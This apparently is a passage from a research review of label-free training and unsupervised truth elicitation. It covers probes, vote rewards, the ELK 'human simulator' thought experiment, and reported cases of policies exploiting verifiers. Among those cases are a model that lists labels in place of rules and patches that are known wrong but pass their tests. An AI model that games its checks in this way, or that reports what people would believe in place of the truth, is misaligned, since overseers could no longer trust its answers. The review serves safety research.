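The political statements in LIAR needed no added feature, because a method can already label them by political leaning instead of accuracy. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions still matched leaning better for every method except some of the ensembles described below.

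Comments from news sites gave a similar result. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but for every method except bootstrapping, the predictions matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. In both datasets, naming the right concept in plain words in the prompt wasn't enough for most methods to single it out.

### Training data with almost no failures

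A developer who wants to detect rare failures will usually have mostly safe examples, which is a problem for methods that look for a division in the data, because there may not be one. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100% and always tested on both correct and incorrect solutions.

CCS should fail if every training solution is wrong. Before training its probe, it removes the average difference between statements that call a solution correct and statements that call one incorrect. When all the solutions are wrong, every statement calling a solution correct is false and every statement calling one incorrect is true, so this step should also remove the difference between true and false.

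CCS and the simpler probe nevertheless did about as well as they did with a balanced training set, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Perhaps some mistakes are more obvious to the model than others, which would leave some information about truth after the subtraction. When trained on only correct solutions, both probes did significantly worse, as expected.

The methods did worse on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. Here Canavan and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75.

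The best result, 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, came from a probe trained only on gold labels for a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this method reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when the training set was balanced.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the study, that results were already low with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length. The data could also make a detector look better than it is. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a detector could rank some sequences correctly by recognising the weaker model's style.

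### Questions without a correct answer

Some questions are too vague or too contested to have a correct answer, and a good method should give them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims, for example about whether the right to bear arms should be a fundamental part of personal liberty. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics:

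$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

*G* and *P* are the scores on mathematics and politics, with averages μ<sub>G</sub> and μ<sub>P</sub>. A method gets close to 1 if it is confident about mathematics and neutral about politics, and 0.5 if it scores both kinds of question the same way.

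Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but relative confidence was below 0.6 for every method that used no labels or relied on labels from an easier task. If the averages are equal, 0.6 means that the political scores vary two thirds as much as the mathematical ones. These methods therefore scored political values almost as confidently as arithmetic.

The two methods scored low for different reasons. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics, a coherent division of the data that has nothing to do with truth. If each kind of question has a variance of 1 and their averages are 2 apart, relative confidence falls to 0.25. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different subjects is unrealistic and made this division easy to find.

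### Ensembles and easier labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track the right concept. They started with 128 or 256 directions in the activations and weighted them in one of two ways:

- **Agreement.** The procedure adds probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise.
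- **Results on the easy task.** A probe gets more weight if it does well at deciding which of two numbers is larger. Under their formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on this task gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

The other remedy was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus an ordinary loss for the easy one. The unlabelled data should help the probe find concepts that matter for the hard task, while the labels from the easy task should exclude concepts unrelated to truth.

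Ensembles built from the main directions of variation gave the best result on LIAR, where their predictions matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. They didn't solve the same problem on the news comments, and no combination was reliable across all the tests. If most of the probes respond to a distracting feature, an ensemble that weights them by agreement will too. Labels from an easier task help only if the distracting feature gives the wrong answer on that task. Political leaning doesn't affect which number is larger, so labels from number comparisons can't train a probe to ignore it.

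### Truth and predicted human belief

The hardest distracting feature to exclude is what people would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions about what is happening in the vault.

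The developer wants a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and places a screen in front of the camera that shows the room as it was. The two reporters would then label these statements differently:

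| Statement | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault has a camera | True | True |
| The camera is showing the real room | False | True |
| The diamond is in the vault | False | True |
| The diamond is not in the vault | True | False |

Both columns pass the negation check and a check that the diamond must be in the vault if the camera shows it there and is showing the real room. The human simulator's account of the night is false, but both accounts are coherent, so a capable model could also predict each label in a column from the others.

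Real people contradict themselves, so a consistency check could catch a reporter that copied their contradictions. But a reporter could instead predict what a careful person would conclude after looking for contradictions and removing them.

Labels on easy questions don't distinguish the two reporters either. If the developer trains only on scenes that people understand fully, people's beliefs about them are true, so both reporters get the same loss. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the human simulator fits the training data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

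### Consistency checks on a human simulator

Christiano and colleagues considered whether comparing answers across many situations could expose a human simulator. Two thefts might be nearly identical except that the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably describing what people can see.

A less obvious check uses correlations. Suppose a harmless-looking action gives a 49% chance of camera tampering, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will appear safe about half of the time. People who don't understand the action think that tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, at 1% each. When a human simulator sees an apparently safe diamond, it therefore assigns each explanation a probability of about 50%. Over many cases it reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of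 the time, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. A direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, without this negative correlation. A check could therefore penalise reporters whose explanations coincide less often than they would if they were independent.

Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people often have to choose between several consistent accounts on other grounds, such as simplicity.

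Cheating might still require so much computation that training would favour direct translation. To remove the pattern, a reporter has to find where people's expectations are wrong, which could mean running the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues think that a smaller model, only somewhat more accurate than people, might find these errors with little computation. However, they call their own argument far from conclusive and leave open whether some consistency check could strongly favour direct translation.

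In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. One prize-winning proposal was another check across situations. In a series of thefts, the fake screen might go up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The last two thefts are nearly the same, but a human simulator abruptly changes its answer because the video no longer shows the screen going up. The proposal penalises such abrupt changes.

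To apply this penalty, a developer has to measure how similar two situations are, and the predictor's internal state may be a poor guide. If that state represents the world in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the situation it represents. A direct translator's answers would then have to change abruptly between similar states, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

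These counterexamples are worst cases constructed on paper, so they don't show that current models become human simulators. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments with Alice and the professor, where the prompt stated the opinion. Those experiments show that labels can track a stated belief instead of the truth, which is easier to arrange than a model working out for itself what people would believe.

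### Failures that leave no trace in training

Researchers could detect all of these experimental failures because they had gold labels. In the LIAR test, Canavan and colleagues compared the predictions with PolitiFact's verdicts. Without those verdicts, a developer would have seen only confident fact-checks, and the loss would not have shown that they followed political leaning. Even the reported accuracy of the unsupervised probes depended on using gold labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

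Testing the method on a standard benchmark first gives limited reassurance, because the method may find the truth on data such as school mathematics only because the truth has no strong competitor there, while the real task may have several. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting AI models that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. No gold labels exist for those cases, so an inadequate detector could go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. Asking people to review a sample wouldn't help if the detector had learned to predict what people believe, because they would agree with its labels.

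## Outside information that is still needed

Label-free training still depends on people, even when nobody judges individual answers. In their survey, Yang and colleagues list objectives, initial data, tools, environments, safety constraints and audits as ways human intent still shapes training. Developers can supply some of these inputs for any task, but the rest require knowing which answers are correct, so they are missing on tasks that people can't judge.

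### Human input in label-free methods

The table gives an example of each kind of input from experiments described earlier:

| Input | Example | If people can't judge the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | ICM failed the poem test because the prompt didn't mention the sun | Available, but may fit several concepts |
| Answer format | Voting needs a program that extracts final answers and recognises equal ones | Available for short answers |
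| Consistency rule | Two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be true | Available if it follows from logic, but not if it comes from gold labels, as on TruthfulQA |
| Sign of a probe | Burns and colleagues used gold labels to decide which end of the probe meant "true" | Unavailable without some other clue |
| Hyperparameters | RESTRAIN's developers chose its penalty by comparing benchmark scores | Only by borrowing from another task |
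| Stopping point | Shafayat and colleagues watched accuracy on about 174 labelled problems | Only by borrowing from another task |

A poor answer checker can change the result of a vote. Suppose three of eight rollouts end in 1/2, two in 0.5 and three in 2. The correct answer, 1/2, has five votes, but a checker that compares answers as text counts 1/2 and 0.5 separately, so 1/2 ties with 2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference.

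The experiments with ICM and bootstrapping relied on more than the balanced labels mentioned earlier. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that each dataset also came with identifiers showing which labels could be true together, and that every example had an objective answer. A developer with unlabelled outputs may not know whether their data meets any of these conditions.

Good settings are also hard to guess. When He and colleagues tuned majority voting, training with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps, while training with eight remained stable for a full pass through the data. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also made the model settle on its majority answers faster. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are, was 1.0 for self-certainty and 1.2 for three other confidence rewards, so a developer can't simply copy settings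 from one reward to another. Reusing a stopping point from a labelled task is also risky, because the timing of collapse depends on the model and the data.

### What a handful of labels can settle

Choosing a probe's sign takes very few labels because there are only two options. If a probe is right on 80% of examples with the correct sign, a majority vote over five randomly chosen gold labels has a 94% chance of picking that sign.

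The developer also needs few labels to choose between two concepts if they label only the examples on which the concepts disagree. Suppose one set of pseudo-labels follows the accuracy of political statements and another follows their political leaning. Statements with the same label in both sets don't help the developer choose. On each of the others, exactly one set is right. If the accuracy-based set is right on 70% of these, a majority of nine gold labels will select it with a probability of 90%.

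This works only if the labels are correct on the examples where a direct translator and a human simulator disagree. The two disagree only where people are mistaken, so labels from those people would favour the simulator.

Measuring accuracy takes more labels. If the true accuracy is 80%, a random sample of 100 gives an estimate with a margin of about eight percentage points either way, and reducing the margin to two points takes about 1,600. A few labels therefore can't distinguish two settings whose accuracy differs by one point, but they can reveal a collapse. A hundred labelled problems would have been enough to detect the drop in a voting run that Gupta and Joshi describe, where the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the vote reward kept rising.

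However, average accuracy can hide damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained without labels lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, although single-answer accuracy stayed flat or rose. A developer can detect such losses by testing the same labelled problems throughout training and comparing the results for each problem.

### Gold labels alongside votes

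Labels can also be used in the training itself. The simplest mixture uses gold labels on some problems and a label-free reward on the others. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, found that the unlabelled problems added little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems, then repeated the training with 3,000 unlabelled problems added. Average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, depending on the label-free reward.

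Their own method, TraPO, uses the labelled problems to decide which votes to trust:

1. **Warm up.** Train only on the labelled problems, but sample answers to all of them.
2. **Record pass rates.** In each pass through the data, note the share of rollouts that match the gold label or, on unlabelled problems, the majority vote.
3. **Compare histories.** Compute the cosine between each unlabelled problem's list of pass rates and the average list for the labelled problems.
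4. **Select.** Train on the unlabelled problems with the most similar histories, along with the labelled ones.

The results, in percent, were:

| Gold labels | Unlabelled problems | Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | Majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Gold labels | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Gold labels and votes | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
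| 4,000 | 0 | Gold labels | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 | 0 | Gold labels | 45.5 | 57.3 |

The untrained model scored 19.0% on mathematics, so the first 1,000 labels produced more than three quarters of the gain from all 45,000. Some of that gain probably has little to do with the labels, since random rewards also raise this model's scores. TraPO then added 3.2 points, nearly as much as another 3,000 labels.

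According to the paper's abstract, TraPO with 4,000 labels beat training on all 45,000 on every benchmark. But in the detailed results, TraPO scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), and its average advantage in mathematics was only 0.1 points.

TraPO's cosine similarity measure also ignores the overall size of the pass rates, so a history of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 matches one of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 perfectly. A wrong answer that steadily gains votes can therefore look like successful learning. The measure was still informative in practice, because accuracy was over 40% higher on the tenth of problems with the most similar histories than on the tenth with the least similar.

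*GeoMin* (2026) reports beating full supervision with 10% of the labels. It uses labelled problems to learn how the features of correct and incorrect solutions differ, then uses that difference to check the rewards the model gives itself on the unlabelled problems.

### Choosing which problems to label

*DE-Venus* (2026) treats the choice of what to label as part of the training process, alongside making pseudo-labels and correcting them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measured how much this choice matters. They define the value of labelling a problem as the distance between two lists of advantages, *A* from the gold label and *Ã* from the vote:

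$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

If the vote is right, the distance is zero and getting the label changes nothing. In the earlier example, with five votes for 50 and three for the correct answer, 40, the distance under GRPO's normalisation is 5.66, the largest possible for eight rollouts. If none of the eight is correct, a gold label gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and the distance is 2.83. The label then prevents a bad update, but there is no correct solution for it to reward.

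Computing the distance requires the gold label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the vote is right, and another estimates how many of the outvoted solutions are correct. The classifiers use the model's activations, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of answers. CARE then buys labels for the most valuable problems, trains on the votes it trusts most, and drops the remaining problems. With gold labels for 20% of the problems, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

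| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% gold labels at random, votes elsewhere | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% gold labels by true distance, votes elsewhere | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Gold labels everywhere | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labelling was no better than using no labels. But CARE also drops doubtful votes, which the methods in the second and third rows keep, so its advantage doesn't come only from choosing problems well. The comparison methods improved when Wang and colleagues trained them on their labelled problems alone. On the smallest model, CARE matched full supervision with labels for 40% of the problems. The researchers aim for the best checkpoint of each run, and finding it takes further labels outside the budget.

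*DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a similar mixture outside mathematics, to check claims against a document. Three of its seven rewards need a gold verdict. For unlabelled claims, it instead computes one of these three from agreement with the majority verdict. This should work best when the document clearly settles the claim, since most rollouts will then reach the correct verdict.

### Checking instead of labelling

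A reward can work without labels or votes if checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Four different numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting every order, operation and placement of brackets, but checking one expression takes only three calculations. Few people quickly see how to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works.

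Software tests rely on the same difference. He and colleagues cite Absolute Zero, a system that creates its own programming tasks and gets the correct solutions by executing code. A reward of this kind is only as reliable as the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. The same audit found the opposite fault in repair tests written by language models, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the correct patch.

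Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof, but they can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, the theorem can be proved because no such numbers exist. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite reported 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks, including empty statements like this and statements that nobody could prove.

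A proof checker can also make majority-vote answers more reliable. In one method, a model translates the majority answer into a formal statement, and the method accepts the answer only if the statement is proved in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained with gold labels. Of the answers the method accepted, 15.5% were wrong.

Numerical tests, such as the earlier check on antiderivatives, depend on the points chosen. If a program compares slopes only at whole numbers, it will wrongly accept the correct antiderivative plus sin²(π*x*), because the extra term's slope is zero at every whole number. Random test points would almost certainly expose the mistake.

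The DuPO system trains a model to recover the original input from its own output, and uses the quality of the recovery as the reward. For translation, this could mean translating an English sentence into French and back. The model could also recover the sentence perfectly by leaving it in English, so the training needs something else to make it produce French.

Ordinary text can supply rewards too, because it contains the next word of every passage. A method called RLP has the model write some reasoning *z* before it predicts the next token *w* from the context *c*, and rewards the improvement in the prediction. A simple version of this reward is

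$$r = \log p(w \mid c, z) - \log p(w \mid c)$$

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is about 0.69. There is far more text than labelled data, but the reward favours predicting what people wrote, so if most pages repeat a misconception, reasoning that leads to it is rewarded.

He et al. argue that external checks can support longer training because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy improves. But a better policy can find more of a checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to discover a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule assigned to examples. One trained model listed labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run, the reward rose from about step 250 without a matching gain in true performance.

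A weak check can still help if training doesn't rely on it completely. In a study of tool-based checking, only 25% to 39% of the answers the checker approved were correct. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat ordinary voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding answers based on them made results worse.

### A model that checks its own answers

He and colleagues tested whether a model could check its own solutions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model wrote a solution, then responded to a second prompt asking whether it was correct, and this answer was used as the reward. For comparison, they also trained with a confidence reward and with a reward from a program that checked the arithmetic.

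Self-verification clearly beat the confidence reward for both models. The verdicts' accuracy fell around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the true reward kept rising.

An accuracy above 50% isn't enough to show that the verdicts are useful. If 80% of the solutions are correct, a model that approves everything is right 80% of the time, but it rewards correct and wrong solutions at the same rate. The difference between those two rates, *J*, is then zero, and the reward can't guide learning. If half the solutions are correct and the model judges 60% of each kind correctly, *J* is 0.2, so the reward favours correct solutions. The rise in the true reward is better evidence that the verdicts helped.

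Results also depended on the starting model and the wording of the checking prompt. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model learned with only one of them. Choosing between prompts is another decision that is hard to make without gold labels.

Countdown is a favourable test because a few lines of code can check the answers without a model. The experiment doesn't test long proofs in ordinary language or scientific arguments, where checking may require the same knowledge as producing the answer. A model with a false belief about chemistry may write a wrong solution and then approve it because of that belief. The comparison also had no majority-vote run, so it can't show whether self-verification beats voting.

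### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

He and colleagues define the model collapse step of a self-rewarded run as the step at which the majority-vote reward matches the gold reward on fewer than 1% of rollouts. By then, almost every rollout gives the majority answer and is wrong. They propose using this step to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with gold labels, because a model whose confident answers are usually right should take longer to collapse.

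He and colleagues compared how much seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models gained on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO with gold labels. The later a model collapsed, the more it gained. They describe the correlation as strong and show it in a chart. The step at which a model collapsed also predicted the gains better than a common alternative, the increase in the share of problems solved when a model gets 256 attempts instead of one. That measure is misleading on multiple-choice questions, because a model can eventually guess every answer.

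Seven models are a small sample. Under the settings designed for speed, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195. The measure can clearly separate these two groups, but there is much less evidence that it can rank models within either group. The ranking stayed fairly stable when He and colleagues changed the settings.

By the paper's estimate, finding the collapse steps for all seven models takes about 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for the gold-label runs. The estimate assumes 32 problems per step. With 64, the paper's default, the reduction would be about 2.8-fold.

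He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no gold labels, but their definition requires them because it compares the vote reward with the gold reward. A developer could estimate the match between the two rewards on a small labelled sample, or watch for a sudden jump in the vote reward, but the paper's experiments didn't test either substitute.

### Use by AI developers

Companies have used some of these rewards to train models. He and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model that DeepSeek trained with rewards from self-verification, though its procedure differs from theirs. They also cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trained on millions of mathematics problems that a program translated into formal statements. AlphaProof's rewards come from a proof checker, so it isn't an example of a model training on its own labels.

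Wen and colleagues' experiments with Claude came closer to the training of a commercial assistant, because they used ICM labels to train reward models and then assistants. But these were research comparisons, and they don't show that Anthropic trains its public models this way. Employees of the Chinese companies Meituan and Ant Group helped develop CARE and TraPO, but the papers report benchmark experiments, not the training of a product.
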